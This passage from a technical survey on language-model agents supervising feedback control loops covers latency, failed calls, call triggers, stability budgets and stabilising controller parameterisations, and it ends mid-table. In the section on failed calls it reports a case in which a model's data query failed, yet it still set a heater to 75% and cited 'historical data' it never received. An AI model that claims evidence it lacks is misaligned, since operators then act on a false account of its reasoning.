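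Success also depends on how often the robot receives new commands. In one task from *VLALagBench* (2026), a robot with no latency that received new commands every fifth control step succeeded 51.5% of the time. With 50 milliseconds of latency but new commands at every step, it succeeded 70.0% of the time, because its commands were fresher on average. At 200 milliseconds of latency, continuing to move during inference no longer reliably made up for the delay on the two most sensitive tasks.

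*DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) improved a robot's handling of moving objects by discarding out-of-date commands. The model returns batches of 20 commands to be carried out at 25 per second. Inference takes 0.226 seconds, so about the first six commands in each batch are out of date when they arrive. Dropping them raised the success rate from 39.7% to 47.1%. The remaining commands must last until the next batch arrives, so a batch of n commands with a latency of m steps needs n ≥ 2m. In tests with added delay, the success rate held steady until this condition failed.

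Other designs split the model into a slow and a fast part. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the slow part takes about 319 milliseconds to interpret the scene, while the fast part reuses the latest interpretation and produces actions in 4.6 milliseconds. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026), the action path takes 50 milliseconds regardless of the slow model's size. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares four remedies for outdated observations. In one set of simulations, the best remedy made a small correction at every control step and kept the success rate above 90% with delays of up to eight steps. In all these designs, a fast component acts on current measurements, much as an inner loop does.

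### Writing a configuration once

If conditions change faster than the model can answer, the model can set a policy and let ordinary software track the changes. *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Open RAN, an architecture for mobile networks with programmable radio controllers. An operator writes a request, such as prioritizing emergency video around a stadium. A model translates the request once into a policy, and a numerical controller then adjusts the priorities every second as phones move and traffic changes.

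On a real control path, the models took a median of 0.286 to 2.35 seconds to interpret a request, while sending the result took under 25 milliseconds. The fast part of Open RAN has a time limit of one second. Jev, a model that picks values from fixed lists instead of writing text, met that limit on 99.8% of calls. Of two ordinary language models, GLM-5.3-Flash met it on 17.9% of calls and Qwen3.8-Flash on none.

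In simulation, applying the correct policy after 5 seconds instead of 0.1 raised the share of missed service targets by 3.9 percentage points in the first two seconds after a request. At the same settings, the slower language models did not do clearly worse than Jev. Having a model choose the priorities itself every second didn't clearly reduce missed targets in any of 28 comparisons, and increased them in five. The study used one simulation run per setting, and some small differences changed sign when simultaneous events ran in a different order, so slowness could still do modest harm.

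Load had a much clearer effect. At two requests per second, two of the models could not keep up. The slowest 5% of requests waited at least 34.5 seconds for one model and 20.3 seconds for the other before interpretation began.

Tests of isolated calls do not reveal such queues. In *SoK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system that met a 10-second time budget on every request sent alone, but on none when about five requests arrived per second. They also reviewed 139 groups of papers on network control. Fifty claimed that their system fitted a control loop or time budget, but only four had measurements that matched the claim.

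*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources*, a 2026 paper by Li, Vaccarella and colleagues, uses the same division of labour for cloud and edge computers. A small language model turns each management request into a set of discrete parameters, a validator checks them, and a deterministic controller acts every second. The parameters stay in force until someone issues a new request or declares that conditions have changed, so the controller keeps using the old ones after an undeclared change, however quickly the model could have answered.

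### When calls fail

A failed call resembles a lost packet, and holding the last setting is usually the right response. How well this works for the tank depends on which setting is held. Suppose k = 0.5 and the factory starts drawing an extra 0.1 cubic metres per minute just as the model stops answering. If the model had been setting the valve directly, holding the valve position would let the level fall by 5 cm every minute until the tank was empty. If the model had only been setting k and the set point, the inner loop would keep opening the valve until the level settled 10 cm low.

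Even a held setting can be dangerous in some situations:

- The setting was temporary. A set point that the agent raised before an expected peak in demand should expire by itself.
- The plant has changed. The X-15's gain had to fall as the air grew denser, so holding it would have been unsafe even with a perfect inner loop.
- Only half of a change arrived. If the agent switches the tank to the strong integral gain but the call to raise k from 0.2 to 1 fails, the loop tolerates 1.3 seconds of delay instead of 6.4. Software should apply both changes together or neither.

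Late answers also need checking. In Song and colleagues' design, software applies a late plan only if it has not expired and still fits the robot's current state.

How long a setting may have to be held depends on how failures cluster. Du and Chan suggest borrowing two models from networked control. In a Bernoulli model, each call fails independently. In a Markov model, the chance of failure depends on whether the last call failed, so it can describe outages. Suppose a supervisor calls every five minutes and 5% of calls fail. If failures are independent, three in a row happen about once a month. If the failure rate is still 5% but outages last six calls on average, three in a row happen more than once a day.

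An average failure rate can mislead in another way when the plant is unstable without new commands. Suppose its error halves after a successful call and doubles after a failed one. If failures are independent with probability p, a typical run settles whenever p is below 50%. But the average squared error shrinks only if

(1 − p)/4 + 4p < 1,

which requires p to be below 20%. Between 20% and 50%, almost every run eventually settles, but rare strings of failures cause such large deviations that the average grows without limit.

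Failed tool calls are harder to detect, because the model may still return an answer. In *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), a model controlling a heater queried a database of past experiments. The first query returned the start and end times of one experiment, but the second, which should have fetched the measurements, failed. The model still set the heater to 75% and cited "historical data". The proposed remedy is for software to check that the evidence exists before accepting an action. On the tank, software could reject any set-point shift that relies on a demand forecast if no valid forecast is available.

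### Deciding when to call

Calling the model at fixed intervals is simple, but most calls during quiet periods lead to no useful change. *E³-Agent* (2026), which describes an agent that manages AI workloads on edge devices, warns that periodic calls waste money and make the agent react to short-term noise. The agent instead calls its language model when a device enters or leaves an abnormal state, when predictions and measurements disagree for a sustained period, and at a few points during start-up.

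A call to the model is worth making when the expected improvement, over the time the new settings would stay in force, outweighs the resources the call uses and the disturbance to the loop. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) expresses many rules for deciding when to call in one form, which computes a risk score from the history so far and calls the model when the score reaches a threshold. The analysis leaves out worst-case execution times and queues, so a good trigger can still produce an answer that arrives too late.

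Event-triggered control offers a precise rule for a simple case. Suppose software sets the tank's valve from a level reading x_k and holds the valve still. It takes a new reading only when the level has moved far enough:

|x_k − x| ≥ σ|x|.

For V = x², the decay is then at least

dV/dt = −2k·x·x_k ≤ −2k(1 − σ)V,

so any σ below 1 keeps the loop stable. With k = 0.5 per minute and σ = 0.5, readings are 40 seconds apart, and V is still guaranteed to shrink at half its original rate.

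This regular spacing disappears when a disturbance pushes the level through the set point. The threshold approaches zero as x does, so ever smaller movements trigger a new reading. In the equations, infinitely many readings occur before the level reaches the set point. Adding a constant ε to the threshold prevents this. If the level moves no faster than v, readings are then at least ε/v apart. With a constant of 1 cm and a top speed of 5 cm per minute, they are at least 12 seconds apart.

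A supervisor's own actions can cause bursts of calls. Suppose software calls the model whenever the level is more than 3 cm from the set point. If the model moves the set point by 5 cm, the level is suddenly 5 cm away and triggers another call, although nothing is wrong. Comparing the level with its expected response to the move avoids this. It also helps to add hysteresis, so that the trigger re-arms only after the deviation falls below a second, lower threshold.

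These measures do not limit calls when many loops share one model. If a power dip sets off ten alarms at once and each answer takes 8 seconds, the last answer arrives after 80 seconds. A minimum interval between calls from the same loop limits the backlog, and software can merge waiting requests into one that uses the latest data. The software should also make an occasional scheduled call, because a broken trigger produces no calls, just like a plant running normally.

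### A wrong reference and a wrong gain

Du and Chan's treatment of wrong answers as bounded disturbances suits references but not unrestricted gains, because a gain error multiplies the state. A plant that is unstable by itself shows how much this matters. Here the model chooses the feedback gain θ:

dx/dt = x − θx.

Suppose the ideal gain is 3, so that dx/dt = −2x. If the model gets only the reference wrong, by an amount r, the equation becomes

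dx/dt = x − 3(x − r) = −2x + 3r.

The state settles at 1.5r, wherever it starts.

A gain error δ changes the equation differently:

dx/dt = −(2 + δ)x.

With δ = −1, the decay slows from rate 2 to rate 1. With δ = −2.5, the state grows as e^(0.5t) and doubles every 1.4 units of time. The loop is stable only when δ > −2, so knowing that |δ| never exceeds 2.5 would not help. A bound on the gain error is useful only if every error it allows keeps the loop stable.

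Clipping the gain to a verified range provides that bound. If the measurement in this loop is 0.2 units of time old, the loop is stable for any fixed gain between 1 and about 7.2. Software could then clip the gain θ to between 1.5 and 6, where every fixed gain makes the state decay at a rate of at least 0.5. With the gain clipped, reference errors and outside disturbances again have bounded effects.

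A clipped answer can still be poor. At θ = 1.5, a reference error of r moves the state by 3r, twice as far as at the ideal gain. In loops with more than one state, changes within the range still need a rate limit or a minimum dwell time. The verified range also has to hold for the real plant, including its delays. If the measurement delay in this example grew from 0.2 to 0.4, the upper limit of stability would fall from about 7.2 to 3.3, and much of the permitted range would make the loop unstable.

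### Why a small error probability may not be enough

Without clipping, safety depends on how rare dangerous errors are, and that depends heavily on the error distribution. In this example, an error is dangerous if δ is below −2. Suppose errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the model is called every 15 minutes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a dangerous one occurs about once in 32,000 calls, or every eleven months. If they follow a heavier-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom scaled to the same standard deviation, a dangerous one occurs about once in 320 calls, or every three and a half days.

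A test that finds no dangerous errors in n independent calls supports a rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the lower rate of one in 32,000 applies would therefore take about 96,000 calls without a dangerous error, or 2.7 years at this pace. The heavy tails of the t distribution also make the expected size of the state infinite after a single call, even though most runs settle, because a very large negative δ makes the state grow exponentially fast. Clipping removes this problem because it limits how fast the state can grow or guarantees that it shrinks.

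The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose each answer stays in force for one unit of time, and a bad answer means δ = −2.5. One bad answer multiplies the state by 1.65, and the next good answer shrinks it to about a seventh of that value. Six bad answers in a row multiply the state by 20. If 1% of answers are bad and errors are independent, six in a row would almost never happen. But a model that receives nearly the same prompt each time may repeat its mistake, as two models did in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulations when they kept requesting more reflux from a draining drum.

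Errors may also become more likely as the state moves away from its target, because the logs then look less familiar to the model. In this example, the state tends to grow once more than 80% of answers are bad. A model could give bad answers 1% of the time near the target and 90% of the time far from it. Tests in normal operation would find the 1%, but a large disturbance could push the plant into the region where the model's answers keep moving it away from the target. An error rate therefore applies only to the range of states in which it was measured.

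## Adding the effects up in one stability condition

Retuning, switching and latency each slow the decay of a Lyapunov function. Separate checks compare each effect with the full decay rate. The tank's limits pass these checks. The rate limit on k uses a quarter of the decay rate, the six-minute minimum between changes of integral gain is long enough if the measurements are current, and the valve loop's latency of one second is below the 1.3 seconds at which the loop becomes unstable.

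However, the last two can fail when combined. Suppose k stays at 0.2 and the level reading is one second old. If the supervisor repeatedly holds the mild gain for 7.9 minutes and the strong gain for 6.8 minutes, oscillations grow by about 23% per cycle. The latency cancels most of the damping under the strong gain, so the loop needs at least about 9.4 minutes between switches instead of six. Eslami and Yu combine all such effects in one inequality in their Theorem 2.

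### Deriving the condition

The theorem covers an agent that retunes parameters θ, revises goals ζ, switches controllers and changes the workflow. Write ξ for the plant state together with the agent's memory. Each combination of controller and workflow has its own Lyapunov function, and V is the one for the combination in force. The theorem assumes that:

- with θ and ζ frozen, V decays at rate γ or faster;
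- retuning at a speed of up to ρ adds at most L_θ·ρ·V to dV/dt;
- revising goals at a speed of up to η adds at most L_ζ·η·V;
- a total latency of up to τ̄ adds at most β·τ̄·V;
- a switch of controller multiplies V by at most ν_σ, and a change of workflow by at most ν_c.

Between jumps, the chain rule adds up the first four effects:

dV/dt ≤ −γV + L_θρV + L_ζηV + βτ̄V = −λV, where λ = γ − L_θρ − L_ζη − βτ̄.

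Over a time T with N_σ switches and N_c workflow changes, V therefore satisfies

V(T) ≤ ν_σ^(N_σ) · ν_c^(N_c) · e^(−λT) · V(0).

If the average dwell times are τ_a for controllers and τ_c for workflows, then N_σ ≤ N₀ + T/τ_a, and a similar bound holds for N_c. Substituting these bounds turns the jumps into two more rates, ln ν_σ/τ_a and ln ν_c/τ_c. V shrinks exponentially if

γ > L_θρ + L_ζη + βτ̄ + ln ν_σ/τ_a + ln ν_c/τ_c.

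The difference between the two sides, μ, is the remaining decay rate. The proof also requires that solutions exist for all time and never jump infinitely many times in a finite time. A timer on each kind of jump ensures the second requirement.

### Repairing the theorem

The last step of the proof turns the bound on V into a bound on the state. This step assumes that V lies between two fixed multiples of |ξ|² + |θ|² + |ζ|², which conflicts with the decay assumption. The conflict remains in the paper's fourth version, dated 24 March 2026.

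On the tank with k = 0.5, V would then have to be positive even when the level error x and the accumulated error z are both zero. With k frozen, V would have a positive minimum over x and z. The slope of V is zero at that minimum, so no motion of x and z can reduce V there, yet the decay assumption requires V to shrink at rate γ. Both assumptions can hold only if θ and ζ are zero. The printed conclusion would also be undesirable, since every gain would converge to zero and leave the tank without a controller.

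The repair is to bound V by the plant and memory state alone:

α₁|ξ|² ≤ V(ξ, θ, ζ) ≤ α₂|ξ|² for all permitted θ and ζ.

Eslami and Yu's Theorem 1, which covers only retuning and switching, already bounds V by the plant state alone. With this change, the rest of the derivation goes through and gives

|ξ(T)| ≤ C·e^(−μT/2)·|ξ(0)|.

The constant C contains α₂/α₁ and the growth from any burst of jumps that the chatter bounds allow. The repaired theorem proves that the plant and memory settle, but not that the parameters and goals do. It proves only that the plant tolerates their motion as long as they stay within the permitted set.

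The repaired version still restricts what can count as memory. The tank's accumulated error belongs in ξ because it fades as the loop settles. A language model's log of past calls does not fade, so it must be treated as information outside ξ. Excluding the log does not affect the assumptions about retuning, which hold whatever information the agent uses. A new workflow also has to start with suitable internal values. If the tank is exactly on target and a new forecaster starts with a nonzero internal state, V jumps from zero to a positive number, and no finite ν_c can bound that jump.

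The condition covers goal revision only when the target stays fixed. When the level equals the set point, V is zero, and moving the set point makes it positive. No multiple of V can bound that change, so L_ζ does not exist for set points. Under proportional control with k = 0.5, a set point that rises by 1 cm per minute leaves the level trailing by 2 cm while it keeps rising. *Ultimate Boundedness for Switched Systems with Multiple Equilibria Under Disturbances* (2018) gives the corresponding result for switching between controllers with different targets: an average dwell time guarantees only that the state ends up within a bounded set, and the usual result holds when the targets coincide. The term L_ζη therefore suits goals that change the gains but not the target, such as the balance between accuracy and valve wear.

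Latency requires a different kind of V. Suppose the level was 10 cm too high a second ago and is now within a millimetre of the set point. The valve is still responding to the 10 cm error, but V depends only on the current state and is almost zero, so no fixed β bounds the effect of the old reading relative to V. Eslami and Yu avoid this problem in their Proposition 1, which combines latency with switching, by using a Lyapunov–Krasovskii functional, a measure that includes the recent history of the state. Theorem 2 also needs such a functional.

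Such certificates exist for some linear loops. *Dwell-Time Based Stability Analysis and L2 Control of LPV Systems* (2020) treats linear systems with a delay and parameters that jump between constant values. It uses a Lyapunov functional that also depends on the time since the last jump. This functional decreases between jumps and does not increase at a jump, provided each parameter value holds for a minimum dwell time.

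### The stability budget

Eslami and Yu call the condition a stability budget because retuning, goal revision, latency and jumps all subtract from the same decay rate γ. For the tank, the delayed reading x(t − τ) is approximately x − τ·dx/dt when the delay is short, so latency lowers the damping from k to about k − k_I·τ. The constant β is therefore about 9 for the strong integral gain, and one second of latency uses 0.15 per minute of the budget.

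| Rates per minute | k from 0.2 to 1 | k from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate γ | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Retuning, with L = 1 and ρ = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Latency of 1 second | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Left for switching | 0 | 0.30 |
| Required average interval | No interval is long enough | 4.1 minutes |

In both columns, a switch can multiply V by up to 3.4 (ln 3.4 ≈ 1.23), slightly more than the 3.0 for k = 0.2 alone. If the lowest permitted k were raised from 0.2 to 0.5, even the inventory's original five-minute minimum would be long enough.

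The zero in the first column is pessimistic because it adds worst-case effects that never occur together. Retuning uses the most of the budget at k = 1 with the mild gain, whereas latency uses the most with the strong gain. At k = 0.2 with the strong gain, retuning uses only about 0.01 per minute, which leaves 0.04 for switching and allows an average of one switch every half hour. Calculating the total effect at each setting and then taking the worst total wastes less of the budget than adding the worst case of each effect.

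The required interval rises slowly with latency at first and then without limit. With k at least 0.5 and ρ = 0.05:

| Latency in the valve loop | Left for switching, per minute | Required average interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 2.7 minutes |
| 1 second | 0.30 | 4.1 minutes |
| 2 seconds | 0.15 | 8.2 minutes |
| 2.5 seconds | 0.075 | 16 minutes |
| 3 seconds | 0 | No interval is long enough |

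Faster retuning also lengthens the interval. With one second of latency, the interval doubles to 8.2 minutes when k can change by 0.2 each minute instead of 0.05.

A loop that uses the whole budget recovers very slowly from disturbances. With one second of latency and a switch every five minutes, the remaining decay rate μ is about 0.05 per minute, and an oscillation is guaranteed to halve within 26 minutes. With a switch every ten minutes, it is guaranteed to halve within about eight minutes.

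### Several agents drawing on one budget

Suppose one agent retunes the tank's proportional gain, k, and another chooses the integral gain. With k at least 0.5 and one second of latency, they share a limit of 0.35 per minute. Changing k by 0.2 each minute uses 0.20 of this, and switching the integral gain every six minutes uses 0.205. Each agent would find its own use well within the limit, but their total of 0.405 exceeds it.

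Eslami and Yu conclude that when separate agents control these rates and share no internal state, no single agent can in general verify the condition. They propose either a shared budget or a supervisory mechanism that regulates all the agents, and leave the design to future work. A simple shared budget would give each agent a fixed share in advance. The tuning agent could have 0.05 and the switching agent 0.25, with 0.05 in reserve. Each agent could then check that it stays within its share, and the software in front of the controller could enforce both limits. Agents that control the same rate need a common limit, because two agents that each switch every eight minutes together produce a switch every four minutes on average.

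Fixed shares work because γ, L and ν are worst-case values that hold whatever the agents do. A check based on each agent's behaviour in isolation does not have this property. Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, analyses adaptive models that influence one another. With two agents, and with noise and the common reference left out, the equations are

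dw₁/dt = −αw₁ − c·w₂, dw₂/dt = −αw₂ − c·w₁.

Alone, each agent's state w decays at rate α. The difference w₁ − w₂ decays at rate α − c, so it grows as soon as the coupling strength c exceeds α. For more agents, the loop is stable only if

c < α/|λ_min|,

where λ_min is the most negative eigenvalue of the matrix that records who influences whom. In Nagaraj's example with five agents and α = 0.1, the limit is 0.40 if every agent influences every other, 0.124 if they form a ring and 0.10 if all influence passes through one hub. The same five agents, each stable alone, can therefore be stable in one arrangement and unstable in another.

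The model is linear, with the same decay rate for every agent, and Nagaraj's numerical studies simulate this model, not trained networks. Still, the model shows why the connections between agents need checking as well as the agents themselves.

### The two published cases

Eslami and Yu test the budget on a plant with two states and two modes:

dx/dt = A_σ·x(t) + A_d·x(t − τ̄), with σ = 1 or 2.

The simulation uses γ = 0.609, ν = 2.2, L = 0.8 and β = 2.5. Each switch counts as a change of both controller and workflow, so a single jump term covers both. The simulation includes no goal revision, so it does not test that part of the theorem.

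| Rates per second | "Stable" case | "Unstable" case |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | ρ = 0.15, τ̄ = 0.03 s, τ_a = 4.0 s | ρ = 3.5, τ̄ = 0.20 s, τ_a = 0.4 s |
| Decay rate γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Retuning, 0.8ρ | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Latency, 2.5τ̄ | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Switching, ln 2.2/τ_a | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Margin | +0.217 | −4.662 |

The first simulation converges and the second diverges, as expected from the signs. Eslami and Yu also map stability over a range of dwell times and latencies. At zero latency the simulated boundary is close to the predicted 1.30 seconds, and it moves steadily towards longer dwell times as latency rises.

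The boundary is credible because, with the printed matrices, zero latency and equal time in each mode, the loop loses stability below about 1.27 seconds. The way the boundary moves with latency also supports the general claim that slower loops need slower switching. But the prediction uses the wrong decay rate, so it matches the boundary at zero latency only by coincidence.

**The decay rate.** With the delayed term included, the matrix that governs the second mode at zero latency is

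A₂ + A_d = [−3.117, 0.484; −4.696, 0.652].

Its eigenvalues are −0.102 and −2.363, so γ for a quadratic V is at most twice 0.102, or 0.204. The margin in the "stable" case then becomes

0.204 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = −0.19.

With the published constants, the stability condition also holds for some switching patterns that diverge. The theorem covers every pattern with the stated average dwell time, including uneven ones. One such pattern, with zero latency and no retuning, alternates half a second of mode 1 with 7.5 seconds of mode 2. Its average dwell time is 4 seconds, as in the "stable" case, and the published constants give a margin of +0.41. But the state grows by a third every eight seconds, because mode 1 amplifies it quickly and mode 2 hardly reduces it. Patterns of this kind can diverge at average dwell times of up to about 5.4 seconds. A fixed four-second minimum excludes the half-second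 interval, so this divergence is compatible with the convergence Eslami and Yu report.

Raising ρ from 0.15 to 3.5 in the "stable" case would lower the margin from +0.217 to −2.46, but x would follow exactly the same path and still converge, because θ does not appear in the plant equation. The simulations therefore don't test how retuning combines with switching and latency.

The same example shows that a negative margin does not prove instability. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a negative margin only means that this V and these constants do not certify the loop as stable. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the theorem is conservative but still call the sign of the margin "a reliable leading indicator of instability". In their simulations, the margin is a constant that anyone could calculate before the run starts, so a negative value before x grows gives no information about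 how x is behaving.

The "unstable" case does diverge, but switching alone can explain it. Even with no latency and no retuning, alternating between the modes every 0.4 seconds nearly doubles the state every 0.8 seconds.

### Which latencies to count

Eslami and Yu define τ̄ as the largest total latency, including latency from commands, retuning, tools, controller choice, workflow changes and goal revision. For the tank, the latencies in the inventory add up to about 15 minutes. With β at 9, the latency term would be about 135 per minute, while the decay rate in the table above is at most 0.5. The tank would fail the condition even if the supervisor hardly ever acted.

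Latencies add up when one process waits for another. A set-point decision that waits two minutes for a forecast and then takes one minute is three minutes late. But the valve controller doesn't wait for the forecast, the set-point decision or the decision about k. Its level readings are at most one second old, and only that second belongs in βτ̄. If an estimator or tool supplied those readings, its latency would belong there too.

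Adding a term for the latency of retuning counts the same risk twice, because the assumption behind L_θρ holds however old the agent's information is. Old data can lead to a poor choice of k, but it cannot make k move faster than the rate limiter allows or leave its permitted range. Similarly, ν bounds the jump in V at every state, so it covers a switch based on an old log. Set-point corrections still need the separate delay check for the slow loop they form.

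### Estimating the constants and dividing the budget

For a loop with a known plant model, an engineer can proceed as follows.

1. Write the closed-loop equations for every permitted combination of controller, workflow and parameter range. Keep the delayed terms when setting the latency to zero.
2. Choose one V for each combination and compute γ, L and ν from the same set of functions. In a linear loop, check that γ is no more than twice the decay rate of the slowest eigenvalue.
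3. Measure the worst latency between sensor and actuator with the agent running. Recompute the decay rate at that latency to estimate β, and use a functional that includes the state's history if the loop needs a proof.
4. Subtract the latency cost first, because nobody can change it while the plant runs. Then set aside enough for model error and for the recovery speed the plant needs, and divide the rest between retuning and jumps.
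5. Search for switching patterns that diverge within the proposed limits, including very uneven ones. One such pattern proves that a constant or an equation is wrong.

For linear modes with no delay and fixed parameters, a direct test can replace γ and ν. *On the necessity of looped-functionals* (2014) gives one for switching in which each mode stays in force for a time between T_min and T_max. It looks for a matrix P_i for each mode such that

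e^(A_iᵀt)·P_i·e^(A_i·t) < P_j for every t from T_min to T_max and every other mode j,

where "<" means that the difference is a negative definite matrix. In other words, V is lower at the end of every permitted interval than at its start, even if it rises in between. This avoids much of the pessimism that comes from using one decay rate and one jump factor for all modes.

When the plant model comes from data, its error needs a bound as well. *Input-to-State Stability Certification via Projection Residuals for Koopman Learning Control* (2026) uses conformal calibration, which ranks the errors from complete runs made under the same conditions. After 99 runs, for example, the error in the next one stays below the largest so far with a probability of at least 99%. This bound is one input to a stability proof, and it assumes a fixed controller. An agent that retunes the loop changes the conditions,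 so 99 runs at k = 0.5 provide no such bound at k = 0.9.

If the loop has a rate limiter, timers and a fixed list of controllers, using a language model makes γ, L, ν and β no harder to find. But if the model may write new controllers or workflows during operation, nobody can compute γ or ν in advance, because the controllers do not exist yet. If goals are free text, L_ζ and η also have no agreed meaning, because there is no standard measure of how far "save energy" is from "protect the pump" or how fast a model moves between them.

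The other gap is the model's behaviour. Du and Chan point out that language models lack Lipschitz continuity, a fixed limit on how much a small change in input can change the output. Analyses of learning controllers rely on this property, and without it only software can bound how fast the model's preferences change. A stability proof also requires a uniform bound on the size of the model's errors, which Du and Chan find that existing statistical methods do not yet supply. The model's output probabilities are not a reliable measure of its error rate, because it can be confident when it is wrong.

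## Confining the agent to controllers that keep the loop stable

The stability budget does not cover an agent that writes new controllers during operation, so that agent needs a different kind of limit. Software can restrict what the agent writes to a form in which every possible output describes a controller that keeps the plant stable.

### Reacting only to surprises

The best-known form of this kind is the Youla parameterisation, which Youla and co-authors published for linear plants in 1976. It is simplest when the plant is already stable, on its own or because an inner loop stabilises it.

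Take the tank with an inner loop at k = 0.5 per minute, and read its level once a minute. About 60% of an error remains from one reading to the next. An extra controller may add inflow on top of the inner loop:

x_t = 0.6·x_(t−1) + u_(t−1) + w_t.

Here u is the rise in level, in centimetres, that the extra inflow causes by the next reading. The disturbance w is everything the model doesn't predict, such as a change in the factory's draw.

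If the extra controller reacts to the level error itself, with u = −g·x, the loop is stable only for g between −0.4 and 1.6. In the Youla form, the controller first subtracts what the model predicted:

ŵ_t = x_t − 0.6·x_(t−1) − u_(t−1).

Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, call such differences "surprises". The extra controller's command depends only on them, for example through u_t = −q·ŵ_t. If the model is exact, ŵ equals w, which the controller's commands don't affect, so the controller adds no feedback and no value of q can make the loop unstable. With q = 0.6, the controller removes an unexpected 1 cm rise within a minute. With q = 10, the loop is still stable but performs terribly, because the controller responds to the same rise by pushing the level to 9.4 cm below the set point. The inner loop then removes 40% of the error each minute.

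Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, prove the general result for nonlinear plants. The command is u = M(ŵ), where M is any stable operator, meaning a rule that turns the history of surprises into commands and gives a bounded output for every bounded input. If the model is exact, M receives only the disturbance, so bounded disturbances produce bounded commands. A stable plant with bounded commands and disturbances has a bounded state. The proof also works with "of finite total energy" in place of "bounded".

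They also prove the converse, that every controller which keeps the plant stable corresponds to some stable M, so requiring M to be stable excludes no stabilising controller. For example, direct feedback with g = 0.5 corresponds to the filter u_t = 0.1·u_(t−1) − 0.5·ŵ_t.

For a language model, the form could be as simple as ten numbers that weight the last ten surprises:

u_t = −(q₀·ŵ_t + q₁·ŵ_(t−1) + … + q₉·ŵ_(t−9)).

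Any ten finite numbers give a stable M. The model can take minutes to choose the numbers because ordinary software computes the surprises and the commands.

### What an inaccurate model does

Suppose the valve delivers 10% more water than the model assumes. The surprise then contains a trace of the controller's last command:

ŵ_t = w_t + 0.1·u_(t−1) = w_t − 0.1·q·ŵ_(t−1).

The feedback is back, and the loop diverges if q exceeds 10. Furieri and colleagues give a general limit in terms of gains. The gain of an operator is the largest ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input. Write Γ_M for the gain of M, Γ_F for that of the real plant and Γ_Δ for that of the model error. The loop is stable if

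Γ_M < 1/(Γ_Δ·(Γ_F + 1)).

| Water delivered by the valve | Largest q the formula guarantees | Largest q that is actually stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more than modelled | 28 | 100 |
| 10% more | 2.7 | 10 |
| 50% more | 0.42 | 2 |

The formula's limit is about four times stricter than necessary here, but the limit disappears as the model becomes exact. The usual small-gain theorem does not use a plant model, so it would cap the extra controller's gain at 0.4 even if the model were perfect. With the ten-number form, the gain of M is at most the sum of the numbers' absolute values, so software can enforce the limit by scaling the numbers down. An engineer still has to supply a bound on the model error, and that error can grow as the valve wears.

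### Nonlinear plants and neural networks

Nonlinear versions of Youla's result date from 1982, but Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024) write in *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* that they know of no extensive use of them in real systems. One reason is that the formulas often contain an operator inverse, which makes numerical optimisation difficult. The recent work avoids the inverse by running a copy of the plant model inside the controller, as in the tank example. M is a neural network that is stable for every value of its weights, such as a recurrent equilibrium network, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the weights without leaving the set of stabilising controllers. Galimberti and colleagues extend the method to controllers that receive only some of the plant's outputs, with disturbances at both the sensor and the actuator.

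Barbara and colleagues also cover unstable plants, provided that engineers already have a stabilising base controller and an observer, which is software that estimates the hidden state. They find that the effect of the starting state can persist in a nonlinear loop, unlike in a linear one. In their example, this effect fades in the plant, the observer and M separately, but two runs of the complete loop under the same constant disturbance settle into different motions, depending on where they started. On a nonlinear plant, the observer's error can depend on the command even when the model is exact, so some feedback passes through the surprises. The state stays within a band whose width depends on the disturbance, but a test from one starting point may not predict behaviour from another.

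A controller that stabilises a nonlinear plant from every starting state is often unavailable. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (Furieri, 2026) requires only a linear controller that stabilises the plant near the target. For plants whose command enters linearly, every controller that gives local exponential stability is such a linear feedback plus the output of stable internal dynamics. The theorem doesn't give the size of the stable region, which can differ from one controller to the next. An agent could therefore use only controllers of this form and still shrink the region until an ordinary disturbance takes the plant outside it.

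### When replacement brings the feedback back

In all these results, M is fixed. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) studies what happens when software keeps replacing M. Each new operator starts with an empty memory. Its first input is the current state, so that it can respond to where the plant is now, and its later inputs are surprises as usual.

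That first input is enough to destabilise the tank. Suppose the model is exact and M is u_t = −2·ŵ_t. If M stays in place, an initial error of 1 cm becomes −1.4 cm, then −0.84 cm, and fades. If software reloads the same operator every minute, each command becomes −2 times the current error. The error then goes from 1 cm to −1.4, 1.96 and −2.74 cm and keeps growing, even though the agent hasn't changed the controller.

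Another remedy is available for linear systems. Hespanha and Morse proved in 2002 that a linear plant stays exponentially stable when software switches among stabilising linear controllers, if it implements them in a suitable form. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) recounts this result, which does not cover neural controllers on nonlinear plants.

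### A gain budget for each update

Saccani and colleagues allow an update only if the state is small enough for the new operator's gain. At update i, with the state at x, the rule is

Γ_F·(Γ_M + 1)·|x| ≤ r_i.

The engineer chooses in advance the sequence r₁, r₂, … and one upper limit on Γ_M for every update. If the guarantee concerns total energy, the squares of the r_i must have a finite sum.

The proof treats the time between two updates as a window. The state at the start of a window acts like a single extra disturbance. The response in that window is therefore at most

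Γ_F·(Γ_M + 1)·(|x| + the size of the disturbance in the window).

The rule limits the part due to |x| to r_i. The windows don't overlap, so the remaining parts add up to at most a fixed multiple of the whole disturbance. Even infinitely many updates therefore add only a finite amount to the response, and the loop needs no minimum dwell time.

In the time-scheduled version, software attempts an update at regular intervals. It measures the state and calculates the largest gain the new operator may have:

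Γ_M ≤ r_i/(Γ_F·|x|) − 1.

For the tank with an exact model, Γ_F is 2.5. With r_i = 10:

| Error when the update is due | Largest permitted gain |
|---|---|
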